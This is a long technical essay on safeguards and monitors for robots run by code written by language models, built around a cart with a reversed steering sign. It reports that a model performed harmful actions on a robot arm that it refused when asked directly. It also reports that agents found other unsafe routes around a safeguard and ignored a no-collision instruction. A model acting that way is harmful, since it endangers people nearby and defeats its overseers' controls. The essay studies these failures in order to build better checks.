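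Asking a person for help works much less well when the same event affects every vehicle than when only one has a problem. If a network fault stopped 20 delivery carts and one operator needed two minutes for each, the last cart would not move for about 40 minutes, and it might be blocking a fire door. The engineer should mark the places where a cart must not wait and, if the scanners still work, let verified fallback software move a cart stopped there to the nearest bay at 0.3 m/s, a speed at which it can stop within about 0.1 m.

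### Tasks that stop halfway

A safe stop can leave a task unfinished. A cart may be carrying a parcel that the delivery system lists as unloaded, or an arm may be holding a part over a machine. Restarting the program from the beginning can repeat an action that should happen only once.

Repairing the program before it fails can reduce this problem. In *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), when a small model predicts that a step will go wrong, it rewrites parts of the robot program that have not yet run. In simulated robot-arm tasks, this method averaged 0.71 interruptions per task, about 23% fewer than a Code as Policies system using OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2-Codex. The method checks each change, but the program that finishes the task is no longer the exact version the engineer approved. The cart's permission scope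 would not allow such changes during a trip.

*Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (Schlesinger, Guha and Biswas, 2024) presents RoboRepair, a system for recovering from program failures on service robots that fetch things and talk to people. As the robot works, RoboRepair keeps a trace of the places the robot has visited, the objects it has seen, the answers it has received and what it is carrying. When a robot function reports an error or a user interrupts, a language model receives the task, the old program, the trace and the error message. The model then writes a recovery program, which can read the trace and skip completed steps.

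For example, a robot was collecting expense reports from offices when someone told it that he would send his later. The recovery program skipped the offices the robot had already visited. It was also meant to put down the report if the robot had just picked it up, but the published code tests this with Python's `is`, which checks whether two values are the same object in memory. That test can fail even when both values are the text "expense report", so the robot might keep the report without that line raising an exception.

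On 11 simulated tasks, RoboRepair with GPT-4o succeeded in 57.2% of attempts, compared with 16.3% for an earlier system that could handle some errors but could not change its program after an interruption. Eight of the tasks included a user interruption, which favoured RoboRepair. Each task had only one planned error, so the result is weak evidence about longer jobs where several things go wrong.

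RoboRepair starts a repair only when a robot function reports an error or a user steps in. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could therefore keep behaving wrongly without triggering a repair. The cart with the reversed steering sign would do this, and the supervisor would not respond either.

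## Catching wrong logic that raises no error

A silent logic error, such as the cart's reversed sign, leaves the program running normally, so a safeguard can find it only by comparing what the machine does with what it should do.

### How often code runs and still fails

Ying, Du and colleagues (2025), in *RoboInspector*, gave eight language models a range of robot-arm tasks, with instructions that were more or less detailed. This made 216 combinations of task, instruction and model. The researchers then examined the failures and found four kinds of fault:

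| Fault | Example | What the robot does | Would an error-triggered safe mode start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | The model adds an explanation in plain English to the code | Stops, because the code cannot run | Yes |
| Disorder | The program opens the gripper before the arm reaches the bin | Carries out the steps in the wrong order | No |
| Infeasible | The target is visible to the camera but out of reach | Stops at the edge of its reach with the action unfinished | Only if the action has a timeout |
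| Badpose | The gripper reaches a bottle cap at the wrong angle | Pushes the bottle away or damages it | No |

Code that cannot run is the only kind of failure that reliably stops the robot. The weakest models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Turbo, failed mostly in this way, but the others did so much less often. More detailed instructions reduced errors in the order of steps, and bad gripper poses then became the main cause of failure. With better models and instructions, a larger share of failures may therefore raise no error. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models.

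Fu and colleagues measured separately whether a program ran and whether it completed the task. They attribute only part of the lower success rate with basic functions to code that did not run. In one example, a small Qwen model had to stack a red cube on a green one. Its program found both cubes and opened the gripper above the green one, but never picked up the red one. Every call was valid, so the program raised no exception. On a real arm, the model stacked the cubes in 3 of 25 trials, and in 19 of 25 after further training.

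Larger models can make a subtler version of this mistake. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program to put a blue cube on a yellow one. Its `pick_object` function returns `True` once the gripper has closed and moved up 20 cm, without checking whether the gripper is holding anything. If the cube slipped out, the empty gripper would still move to the yellow cube and open, and the program would print "Task completed." A safeguard should not count such a message as evidence of success.

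Programs that people write carefully also fail. Seven of the researchers wrote programs with the same functions and debugged them for a few hours to three weeks per task. Those programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average.

The results from Xu and colleagues also show how often a completed task involved a collision. Their coding agent, whose prompt forbade touching the obstacle, could call on stored skills and on a trained neural network that handled the gripping, so the code was only part of the system. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra over 320 simulated episodes:

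| What the agent could use | Finished the task | Avoided the obstacle | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic motion functions | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| Stored skills and the trained network | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| The same, with SafeHarness | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

In the second row, the agent finished the task but displaced the obstacle in 31.2% of all episodes. These episodes make up more than three-fifths of the successes, so an engineer who counted only finished tasks would have chosen the more dangerous version. The skills came from scenes without obstacles, and the agent often replayed them unchanged. When the obstacle stood next to the target, the agent avoided it in only 19.4% of episodes.

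The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger of the skills, because an agent without them sometimes failed before it got near the obstacle. The benchmark also counts any movement of more than 1 mm as a collision, even from a light touch. Still, a stronger model did not solve the problem. With the same skills, the older GPT-5.5 did both in 31.3% of episodes.

### Act-Observe-Rewrite and another reversed sign

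*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) describes a system that had the usual protections against crashes but still ran code with a reversed sign. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rewrites a simulated robot arm's controller between attempts. During an attempt, the controller finds objects in the camera image and moves the arm slightly at each step, without calling a language model.

After the attempt, the agent receives the controller's code, selected images and a record of what happened, including the phases the arm reached and how close it came to the object. It must name the main failure, decide whether the vision, the control logic or the settings caused it, and choose the most useful change. It then writes a new controller.

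Three safeguards limit what a bad controller can do:

- The system compiles the new code in isolation. If the code does not compile, lacks a required function or raises an exception when it starts, the system goes back to the previous working controller.
- It clamps every movement to a fixed range.
- If the controller raises an exception during a step, the arm receives a zero command for that step. Here zero means no movement.

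The hardest task was to stack a red cube on a green one with an accuracy of about 2 cm. To locate a cube, the controller converted its row in the image, *v*, and its distance from the camera, *d*, into a vertical coordinate:

```text
correct:   y =  (v - c) d / f
written:   y = -(v - c) d / f
```

Here *c* is the central row of the image and *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. The minus sign follows the convention of OpenCV, a widely used vision library, but the simulator uses a different convention. The wrong sign mirrors the cube's calculated position across the centre line of the image, so the error is twice the cube's distance from that line. A cube on the line has no error, just as the cart drives straight if it starts in the centre of the corridor. The wrong sign and a related mistake about the camera's axes put the calculated positions 5 to 8 cm from the true ones.

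None of the safeguards could detect this mistake, because the code compiled, the movements stayed within the range and no exception occurred. Going back to the previous controller would not have helped, because it contained the same mistake. The agent had already solved an easier lifting task, which tolerated larger errors.

Versions 0 to 6 never stacked the cubes. The agent had adjusted the arm's movements several times without improving the placement, and concluded that the remaining error was too large and too regular to come from the settings. It then found the wrong sign in the code. Success rose to 33% after it corrected the sign, to 45% after it corrected the axes, and to 91% by version 20.

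This is good evidence that comparing intended and actual results can reveal a fault that error handling misses. However, the agent learned by failing repeatedly, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a corridor with people. The result also depended on the agent, since OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 5.3, solved none of the three tasks with the same number of rewrites.

The remaining 9% of failures also raised no error. The arm completed every phase from gripping to retreating, but its fingers pushed the lower cube and the stack fell. The agent identified the cause but did not find a way to avoid it.

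### Checking the result of each step

An expected-result check tests whether a step achieved its purpose before the next step begins. In one of Fu and colleagues' simulations, an agent wrote a check that measured the cube's height after a lift, and the program tried again if the cube was not at least 15 cm up. The same kind of check would catch an empty gripper in `pick_object`.

The check has to identify the right object, though. In another test, the vision software often marked a can of tomato sauce when it was supposed to find alphabet soup. If the arm picks up the wrong can and the check uses the same software, the check will pass.

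Checks that a model adds after a failure may also be too narrow. In one run, the grasp-planning function returned a position close to the robot's base, although the cube was about 70 cm away. The agent then added a check that rejected any grasp within 20 cm of the base, but a wrong position 30 cm away would still pass. Ying and colleagues gave models their failed code with a description of the fault, which improved success by up to 35%. However, a person had to save the failed code each time.

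The engineer could check whether the cart is returning to the centre line. In one second, its distance from the line shrinks by 39% with the correct sign and grows by about 64% with the reversed sign. A cart that starts 2 cm off centre would be 1.2 or 3.3 cm off after one second, and the side scanners, with an error of up to 3 cm, cannot reliably tell these apart. They can distinguish the two cases if the cart starts 10 cm off, because it would then be about 6 or 16 cm off. The check therefore works only after the cart has drifted quite far.

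An expected-result check also comes too late if the step itself can hurt someone. Checking that the cart has parked correctly does not protect a person who was standing in the dock.

### Checking for progress

A progress check requires some measured quantity to improve at a minimum rate. In SafeHarness, the agent has to plan a new route if the gripper gets stuck more than 3 cm short of the next point on its path. A similar check would have helped in one of Kumar's tasks, where the arm spent all 1,000 steps trying to reach a can. The program was looking for a silver can, but the can looked red in the camera image. A progress check would also catch the rolling-mill program that kept repeating a request the mill ignored.

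The check can pass even when the machine is moving towards the wrong thing. After the agent corrected the colour, the arm moved towards the bin instead of the can because the bin had a small red marker. A check on distance to the dock also passes for the cart with the reversed sign, which approaches the dock at 1.5 m/s while drifting towards the wall.

A progress check must also allow for necessary waiting, such as when a cart waits for someone to leave the dock. The engineer can set the timer to pause while the monitor detects a person, but the control code should not be able to pause it, or a faulty program could wait indefinitely.

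### Comparing with an independent sensor

The cart's side scanners measure its position separately from `offset_from_centre()`. Suppose that function swaps left and right. When the cart is 6 cm left of centre, the function reports 6 cm to the right, a difference of 12 cm. If each measurement can be wrong by up to 3 cm, correct readings never differ by more than 6 cm. An alarm for any larger difference will catch the fault once the cart is more than 6 cm off centre.

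This comparison does not catch the reversed sign in the control code. Both measurements correctly show that the cart is left of centre, and the program then steers further left. The safeguard has to compare the measured position with the command:

```text
if the side scanners put the cart more than 0.05 m off centre,
and the sideways command points away from the centre
at 10 checks in a row, then stop
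```

The 0.05 m threshold is larger than the scanners' error, so the safeguard can determine which side the cart is on. Requiring ten checks, which span about half a second, prevents a stop after one noisy reading. But the rule would also stop a program written to move the cart aside for a trolley. It suits a program that only has to follow the middle of the corridor.

Two sensors can share a weakness. For example, two laser scanners may both miss a glass door, so pairing one laser scanner with an ultrasonic sensor works better there.

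### Running several programs

Redundancy can also apply to the code. Three language models could each write a program for the cart, and the gate could compare the programs' commands. If one program steers left while the other two steer right, the gate can brake or follow the majority.

The benefit of a majority vote among three programs depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each program is wrong on 10% of trips. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong on 2.8% of trips. If half of each program's errors come from a mistake that all three share, the majority is wrong on at least 5% of trips.

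Software engineers have known for decades that separately written programs can share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Language models could share mistakes for similar reasons. The sign in Kumar's controller came from a standard formula, so another model could easily have used the same formula. Programs can also share a fault because they call the same functions. All eight models in Ying and colleagues' tests had trouble opening a wine bottle, succeeding 27% of the time on average even with the most detailed instructions. The researchers blame the motion software, which treated the gripper and the bottle as single points, a flaw that comparing the models' programs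 would not reveal.

Fu and colleagues' system instead collected nine candidate programs, three each from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and another agent combined them into one. The combined programs tended to include more precautions, such as a second way to grip an object if the first one failed. But the agent merges the candidates before the robot moves, so the system can't compare them while the robot is moving.

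Correct programs can also disagree. If one steers left around a trolley and another steers right, the average of their commands leads straight into it. For the cart, the direction rule above is simpler than running three programs, and it does not depend on a second model getting the steering right.

### Code-as-Monitor: letting a model write the monitor

A fixed rule works for the cart because an engineer knows the task in advance. For a robot that receives many different tasks, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, had a model write a new monitor for each stage. It works as follows:

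1. GPT-4o receives camera images and a task, such as moving a pan of bread to the stove. It chooses the next stage and lists the conditions for it. The pan must stay level on the way, for example, and end up above the stove.
2. A second model finds the relevant objects in the images, and software reduces them to a few points, lines or surfaces in three dimensions.
3. GPT-4o writes a short program that calculates from these points whether each condition holds. For the pan, the program might allow a tilt of up to 15°.
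4. Tracking software updates the points as the robot moves, and the monitor checks them without calling GPT-4o again. If a condition fails, the robot stops and GPT-4o receives the reason so that it can plan again.

This is much faster than asking a model about every new image, and it measures distances and angles more accurately. The researchers compared it with DoReMi, which repeatedly asks a model about the images. In a simulated stacking task, the suction cup had a 30% chance of dropping its block at each step. The robot succeeded in 88.3% of runs with Code-as-Monitor and 76.7% with DoReMi. When it had to sweep away half of a group of blocks and then stop, the rates were 75.0% with Code-as-Monitor and 16.7% with DoReMi.

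These are success rates for the whole robot, and the researchers did not measure how often the monitor was right. A failed run could mean the monitor missed a problem, stopped the robot unnecessarily, or detected a problem the robot could not fix. Success fell to 63.3% when there were large errors in where the blocks landed. In another task, using one camera view instead of several reduced success from 65% to 40%, partly because objects hid each other.

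A generated monitor can also contain a silent logic error. If a model wrongly assumes that a positive offset means right of centre, it may repeat the mistake in both the steering code and the monitor. On the cart, such a monitor should only be able to trigger extra stops, and the engineer's fixed limits should still apply.

### SafeHarness: checking a route before each movement

SafeHarness combines a route check, which separate software runs before the arm moves, with a contact rule for gripping or releasing an object beside an obstacle. In Xu and colleagues' tests with GPT-6 Astra, the agent finished the task without moving the obstacle in 18.8% of episodes with neither part, 39.4% with the contact rule alone, 64.4% with the route check alone and 78.1% with both. The route check helped more because the agent's usual way of gripping often left some room around the object, while its usual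 route included no such margin.

In tests on a real robot arm, with GPT-5.5 and 40 trials per method, SafeHarness raised obstacle avoidance from 45.0% to 82.5% and task success from 27.5% to 65.0%. This supports the simulated result, although the real tests covered only two similar tasks.

The researchers suggest that the model loses track of the safety instruction as the conversation grows to hundreds of steps. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the conversation's length. The check works either way because the software stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and applies the same rule every time.

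The software checks only whether the route would hit the obstacle, using an approximate measurement of the scene. It cannot prevent a collision with an obstacle that the vision software missed, and it accepts an unobstructed route to the wrong object.

A route check alone would not catch the cart's reversed sign either, because the planned route down the middle of the corridor is correct. The fault is in the code that should keep the cart on that route, so the monitor also has to measure how far the cart strays from the approved route.

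### The reversed sign, cycle by cycle

Suppose the checks before the trip missed the reversed sign because someone tested the program only from the exact centre of the corridor. On the real trip, the cart starts 2 cm to the left.

In the first cycle, `offset_from_centre()` correctly returns 0.020 m. The program should request 0.010 m/s to the right but requests 0.010 m/s to the left. The gate accepts this because the limit is 0.2 m/s in either direction. The command arrives on time, so it counts as a heartbeat. After 0.05 s the cart has moved 0.5 mm further left, and the program requests a slightly higher speed to the left. If we ignore the response delay, the cart's distance from the centre grows by 2.5% each cycle.

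The table shows when each safeguard would act if nothing had intervened earlier and the scanners read correctly.

| Cycle | Time | Distance left of centre | Requested speed to the left | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 2.0 cm | 1.0 cm/s | All checks pass |
| 1 | 0.05 s | 2.05 cm | 1.03 cm/s | All checks pass |
| 20 | 1.00 s | 3.3 cm | 1.6 cm/s | All checks pass |
| 47 | 2.35 s | 6.4 cm | 3.2 cm/s | The direction rule has counted ten wrong commands and stops the cart |
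| 86 | 4.30 s | 16.7 cm | 8.4 cm/s | The expected-result check finds that the distance has grown since the cart was 10 cm off |
| 89 | 4.45 s | 18.0 cm | 9.0 cm/s | The barrier filter starts reducing the sideways speed |
| 106 | 5.30 s | 27.4 cm | 13.7 cm/s | The position monitor detects that the cart has passed its 27 cm limit |
| 122 | 6.10 s | 40.7 cm | 20.3 cm/s | The gate rejects the requested speed |

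The direction rule acts first, even if the side scanners read 3 cm too low. In that case it acts after 3.3 s, when the cart is about 10 cm off centre. The heartbeat, the progress check and the comparison of the two position measurements never trigger.

Without the direction rule or the expected-result check, the barrier filter acts first and keeps the cart from reaching 27 cm, so the position monitor never detects the fault. If the engineer makes the cart stop after 20 consecutive filter corrections in the same direction, it stops about 5.4 s after the start, roughly 24 cm off centre.

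### Hazards without a fault

A system can behave dangerously even when its code contains no mistake like the reversed sign. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including software bugs. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It applies when a system works as its designers intended but its design or performance is not good enough for the situation. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

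ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. In the driving program that stopped only for stationary cars closer than 5 m, the rule is the insufficiency and a car standing 6.8 m ahead is the triggering condition. The vehicle still drives towards the car even if every part works correctly.

The reversed sign would count as a software fault under ISO 26262, even though it raises no error. But to classify it as a fault, someone has to know what the code was supposed to do, and often nobody has written that down when a model writes a program from a one-line request. In the program that looked for a mug, the model set the robot's speed itself. If that speed turns out to be dangerous, it is hard to say whether the code is faulty or the request was incomplete, but the engineer has to deal with the hazard either way.

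ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Known hazards require a change to the design or to where the system may operate. For example, if a stack of parcels can hide a person from the cart's scanner, the engineer can forbid stacks near the dock or mount a second scanner on the opposite wall. Unknown hazards are harder because someone must first discover them through analysis, testing or experience in service. Neither standard applies to an indoor cart, but the engineer can use the same method.

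### A wrong goal that breaks no written rule

A machine can also do exactly what it was programmed to do, stay within every limit, and still cause harm because the goal is wrong. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) tested this with GPT-6 Astra and a low-cost robot arm. The model chose one movement at a time, so there was no complete program to inspect. The instructions were to put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter and vitamins in a children's snack bowl.

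The system's motion safeguards limited only the arm's range and speed, so they would not prevent it from slowly lowering a knife into a toy basket. The instructions also let Astra give up, but only on goals it could not achieve. Astra refused none of the 15 trials. It completed the harmful action in four and failed in the other 11 because the arm could not handle the object.

Grover then gave the same model the same instructions with the camera images from the start of each trial, and asked whether it would carry them out. The model declined all 15 but accepted all 15 harmless instructions used for comparison, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. While controlling the arm, it had mentioned the harm in 3 of 464 calls and continued the task each time.

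Asking a question before the first movement takes little compute, needs no second model and does not slow the control loop. But with only 15 trials, the true rate of refusal could be as low as about 80%. Grover tested the question on recorded images, not in a running system. All three hazards were obvious from the instruction, so the results do not show whether the model would recognise a danger that appears halfway through a task. A safety reminder in the original prompt might also have helped, but Grover did not test one.

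The question would not catch the cart's reversed sign, because delivering a parcel to the dock is a harmless request. Asking the model to review the code might catch it, but a model that wrote the wrong sign could also overlook it.

Some wrong goals can also go undetected. Suppose the cart should take a parcel of medicine to dock B, but the program sends it to dock D. The cart follows the centre line, waits until the dock is clear and parks correctly, so it breaks no rules. An expected-result check passes because the cart is where the program sent it. The delivery system can catch this mistake by scanning the parcel's label at the dock and comparing it with the order, but that check will also pass if the person who placed the order entered the wrong dock.

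## Testing the safeguards and judging the result

The times at which the cart's safeguards should catch the reversed sign are only calculations. To test whether the real safeguards meet them, an assessor deliberately puts a fault into the working system and records how it responds, a method called fault injection.

### Injecting the faults

The assessor starts with a program that completes the trip correctly, then adds one fault at a time. Early runs take place in a simulator and later ones in a closed corridor, with foam figures instead of people. The starting position, load and obstacles should vary between runs.

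| Fault | How the assessor injects it | What should act first | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | Delete a bracket | Parser | The cart does not start |
| Exception | Make `offset_from_centre()` return no value after 3 s | Supervisor | Stop within 0.05 s |
| Hang | Add an endless loop | Gate | Brake 0.15 s after the last speed command |
| Reversed sign | Remove the minus sign and start 2 cm off centre | Direction rule | Stop after about 2.35 s |
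| Wrong units, out of range | Request 150, in cm/s, instead of 1.5 | Gate | Reject and brake |
| Wrong units, in range | Request 1.0, meant as km/h | Barrier filter, but only near an obstacle | Slow down |
| Stale data | Freeze the reported offset at 0.10 m to the left | Comparison with the side scanners | Alarm after about 1.2 s |
| Wrong order | Call `dock()` without first calling `dock_is_clear()` | Monitor for the order of calls | Refuse the call and brake |

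The km/h mistake is the hardest to catch because the resulting speed is still within the permitted range. The program is meant to drive the cart at 1.0 km/h (0.28 m/s), but the cart travels at 1.0 m/s, which is 3.6 times too fast.

If the checks before the trip work, they will reject many of these programs before the runtime safeguards can be tested. The assessor should record what the checks find, then skip them and run the faulty program. In the simulator, the assessor can also test backups by switching off whichever safeguard acted first and repeating the run. Otherwise the direction rule will always catch the reversed sign, and the position monitor will go untested.

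For each run, the assessor records which safeguard acted, how long it took to act after the first wrong command, when the cart stopped, and whether the cart broke a limit before then. A ceiling camera helps because the cart's own log relies on the sensors under test.

The assessor also needs to test how the safeguards perform when faults affect them. The assessor can freeze the gate, delay the decision module by half a second, cover a scanner or wet the floor.

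### What an overall detection rate can hide

The counts in this table are invented. They describe 1,000 runs in which the assessor skipped every check before the trip except the parser.

| Injected fault | Runs | A safeguard acted | Slowest response | The cart broke no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | 300 | 300 | Before the start | 300 |
| Exception | 300 | 300 | 0.05 s | 300 |
| Hang | 200 | 198 | 0.15 s | 198 |
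| Reversed sign | 50 | 50 | 3.3 s | 50 |
| Wrong units | 50 | 20 | 0.05 s | 45 |
| Stale data | 50 | 34 | 8.2 s | 31 |
| Wrong order | 50 | 28 | 0.05 s | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 930 | | 964 |

A safeguard acted in 93% of the runs, but in only 66% of those with silent errors (the last four rows before the total) and 40% of those with wrong units. The overall rate is high because 800 of the 1,000 faults were easy to detect. If 80% of the faults in real programs were silent, and the rest were split evenly between code that cannot run and code that fails while running, the same safeguards would catch about 73%.

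The safeguards have a perfect score on the reversed sign because the engineer designed a rule for it. Someone other than the designers should choose some of the faults, and the designers should not know them in advance.

The last column includes at least 25 runs with wrong units that stayed within the limits even though no safeguard acted, perhaps because nothing was in the way. With stale data, a safeguard acted in 34 runs but only 31 stayed within the limits, so at least three responses came too late.

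### Measuring ordinary trips

Fault injection doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt a correct program, so the assessor also needs trips without injected faults. Dantas and colleagues treat the safe success rate as the main measure of whether enforcement works. For the cart, it is:

```text
safe success = trips completed correctly without a violation / all trips started
```

No single measure is enough, because each can look good while something else is wrong:

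| Measure | How to calculate it | What a good value can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | The formula above | Whether the failures were late parcels or injuries |
| Missed-danger rate | Dangerous situations without a response, divided by all dangerous situations | Frequent unnecessary stops |
| Fallback frequency | Handovers to the fallback controller per trip | A decision module that misses dangers |
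| False-stop rate | Stops without a danger or fault, per trip | Slow or missing responses to real dangers |
| Time to safe state | Time from the first wrong command until the cart is at rest | Faults that never trigger a response and so have no time to record |

Measuring only task success or only safety is misleading. A machine can finish its task and cause harm on the way, as the coding agent did when it displaced obstacles. It can also avoid every collision by staying on its charger and not doing the task.

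A safeguard can block most unsafe actions and still leave agents unable to finish their tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark for agents that carry out transactions with software tools. The safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in 20 correctly and without a violation, because they found other ways to do something unsafe. This is one study, and its agents did not control robots. The cart's program is also less likely to try an alternative, since it stops after a refusal. But if a model then rewrites the program, the new version may try a different unsafe action, so the assessor should include such rewrites in the tests.

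Zhong and colleagues, who proposed the ladder of four fallback responses, use the missed-collision rate as their main safety statistic. In simulated robot-arm tasks, adding learned predictions to a fixed safety filter reduced this rate from 0.21 to 0.14 and raised task success by 7 percentage points. They report comparing missed collisions "at matched recall". Recall is the share of collisions a system detects, so it should equal one minus the missed-collision rate, which differed between the two systems. It is therefore unclear what the researchers held constant. A rate of 0.14 is still high, since the predictions missed about one collision in seven, so the fixed filter's decision is final in their design.

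### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the cart completes 300 trips without a failure. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a cart that fails on 0.5% of trips would have a clean run of 300 about 22% of the time. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, the assessor looks for the failure probability *p* at which 300 clean trips would happen only 5% of the time:

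```text
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

If a cart completes a series of test trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trips. After 300 clean trips the bound is about 1%, so a cart that makes 100 trips a day could still fail about once a day, and the 300 trips are weak evidence of safety. One failure in 300 trips raises the bound to about 1.6%. The engineer can fix the cause, but the earlier trips then don't count as clean runs of the new version.

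Showing that the cart fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trips without a failure, or 300 days at 100 trips a day. A simulator can do this much faster, but only for hazards that it simulates correctly. Some limits are too strict to demonstrate by testing alone. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's limit for an "extremely improbable" failure, a probability of one in a billion. If the limit is per flight hour, demonstrating it would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers have to combine tests with proofs and measurements of the individual parts.

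The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real service. If all 300 trips start exactly on the centre line, they are close to one test repeated 300 times, and they could all miss the reversed sign. The assessor should draw the starting positions, loads and people's movements from records of the real corridor, and add rare situations as a separate set of tests.

If all 300 trips used one program, the bound applies to that program. If the model wrote a new program for each trip, the bound applies to the model, prompt, checks and safeguards together, provided that future requests are similar.

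Small samples are even less informative for individual faults. In the invented table, the safeguards caught the reversed sign in all 50 runs, but the upper bound on their miss rate for that fault is still about 6%. Comparisons also need many runs. Zhong and colleagues found that their full system succeeded 3 percentage points more often than a version that only reranked the proposed actions, but the difference was not statistically significant with 600 episodes.

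### Two safeguards with the same weakness

Suppose the cart's barrier filter and its decision module each miss 10% of people in the corridor. The chance that both miss the same person is:

```text
P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(module misses, given that the filter missed)
```

If their failures are independent, the last term is still 10%, and the two safeguards together miss 1% of people. But if both use the front scanner and it causes every miss, the last term is 100% and together they miss 10%, so the second safeguard adds nothing. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once.

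Even a modest shared cause of failure has a large effect. If a stack of parcels hides 3% of people from both safeguards, and the safeguards' other misses are independent, together they miss about 3.5% of people. The parcels cause most of those misses, so improving either safeguard's software would help very little.

An assessor can test whether two safeguards fail independently by having both record what they would do while a separate system stops the cart. Suppose each safeguard misses 10 of 100 foam figures. If their failures are independent, they should both miss about one figure. If they both miss nine, multiplying their miss rates would underestimate how often they fail together.

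Besides sensors, both safeguards may share a power supply, a map or a wrong value for braking on a wet floor, any of which could make both fail. The test should therefore include faults in each thing they share, and the engineer should separate the safeguards where a shared fault would do the most harm. At the dock, for example, a scanner on the opposite wall would help more than a duplicate of the front scanner.

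### When the model rewrites the program

Each rewrite by the language model produces a new program, even if it changes only one character, for example by removing the minus sign from the cart's steering.

Evidence for the safeguards can apply to future programs if the safeguards work with any program. To test this, the assessor can replace the control code with a program that always sends the worst command the permission scope allows, such as full speed towards the nearest obstacle. If the safeguards keep the cart within its limits, this is better evidence about future programs than hundreds of trips with a program that works correctly.

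| Change | Evidence that still holds | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a new program with the same permission scope | Tests of the gate, filter, fallback and brakes | All checks of the program before the trip, including simulation |
| The team changes the language model or the prompt | The same | Checks of each program, and any estimate of how often generated programs fail |
| The engineer adds a primitive | Measurements of the brakes and sensors | Tests of the primitive, the rules for its use, and the safeguards during its motion |
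| The cart carries heavier loads | Syntax and type checks | Braking measurements, stopping distances, simulation, and tests of the filter and fallback |
| The scanner gets new software | Braking measurements | Sensor error, margins, and tests for shared misses |

Evidence can also become outdated when nobody changes the software. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model the guarantee is based on. Worn brakes can create such a difference, so the cart needs regular braking tests. Hobbs and colleagues also say that a safety filter should not replace all confidence in the main controller, so a new program must still pass its own checks even if the filter is unchanged.

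An approved program can also become wrong without being changed. If an update makes `offset_from_centre()` return centimetres instead of metres, the program will steer 100 times too strongly. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the description of an interface state its units, its coordinate system and how long a value remains valid, and that engineers keep it as versioned evidence. On the cart, a change to the description of `offset_from_centre()` should cancel the approval of every program that uses it.

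The supervisor can enforce this by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint of the program's text, before each trip. It starts the program only if the approved list contains that hash with the same versions of the primitives, permission scope and safeguards. An agent that rewrites its code during a task needs a narrower permission scope, because nobody can approve each version.

### What the law and standards require

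The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers many robots and would cover the cart, but it generally excludes cars, as well as machines that researchers build for temporary use in laboratories. A company counts as a manufacturer even if it builds a cart only for its own corridors. A machine that lacks only its application software already counts as machinery, so the manufacturer may have to assess the cart before the language model has written any programs for it.

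The regulation states that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. This applies whether or not the error raises an exception, and whether a person or a model wrote the code. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep evidence of changes to it. The log of uploaded safety software versions must cover five years.

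Safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" need a stricter assessment involving an outside body. People wrote the cart's gate, filter and fallback, so this category probably does not cover them. It would be harder to decide whether it covers a monitor written by a language model.

Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy must meet separate requirements. They must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and must keep the data for a year.

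The regulation's definitions do not cover "self-evolving." Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that even a model with fixed parameters may qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells certification services, and its reading is not legally binding. But a cart that receives new logic for each trip seems close enough to the wording that its engineer should plan to meet these requirements.

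Under the regulation, whoever makes a "substantial modification" can also take on the duties of a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain additional protective measures. A new program within the planned permission scope would normally not qualify. Letting the model drive the cart backwards might qualify if the manufacturer never planned for it and the cart now needs a rear scanner connected to its safety system.

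In July 2026, the European Union stopped applying most of the AI Act's high-risk rules directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself still starts to apply on 20 January 2027, the date also given in a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment.

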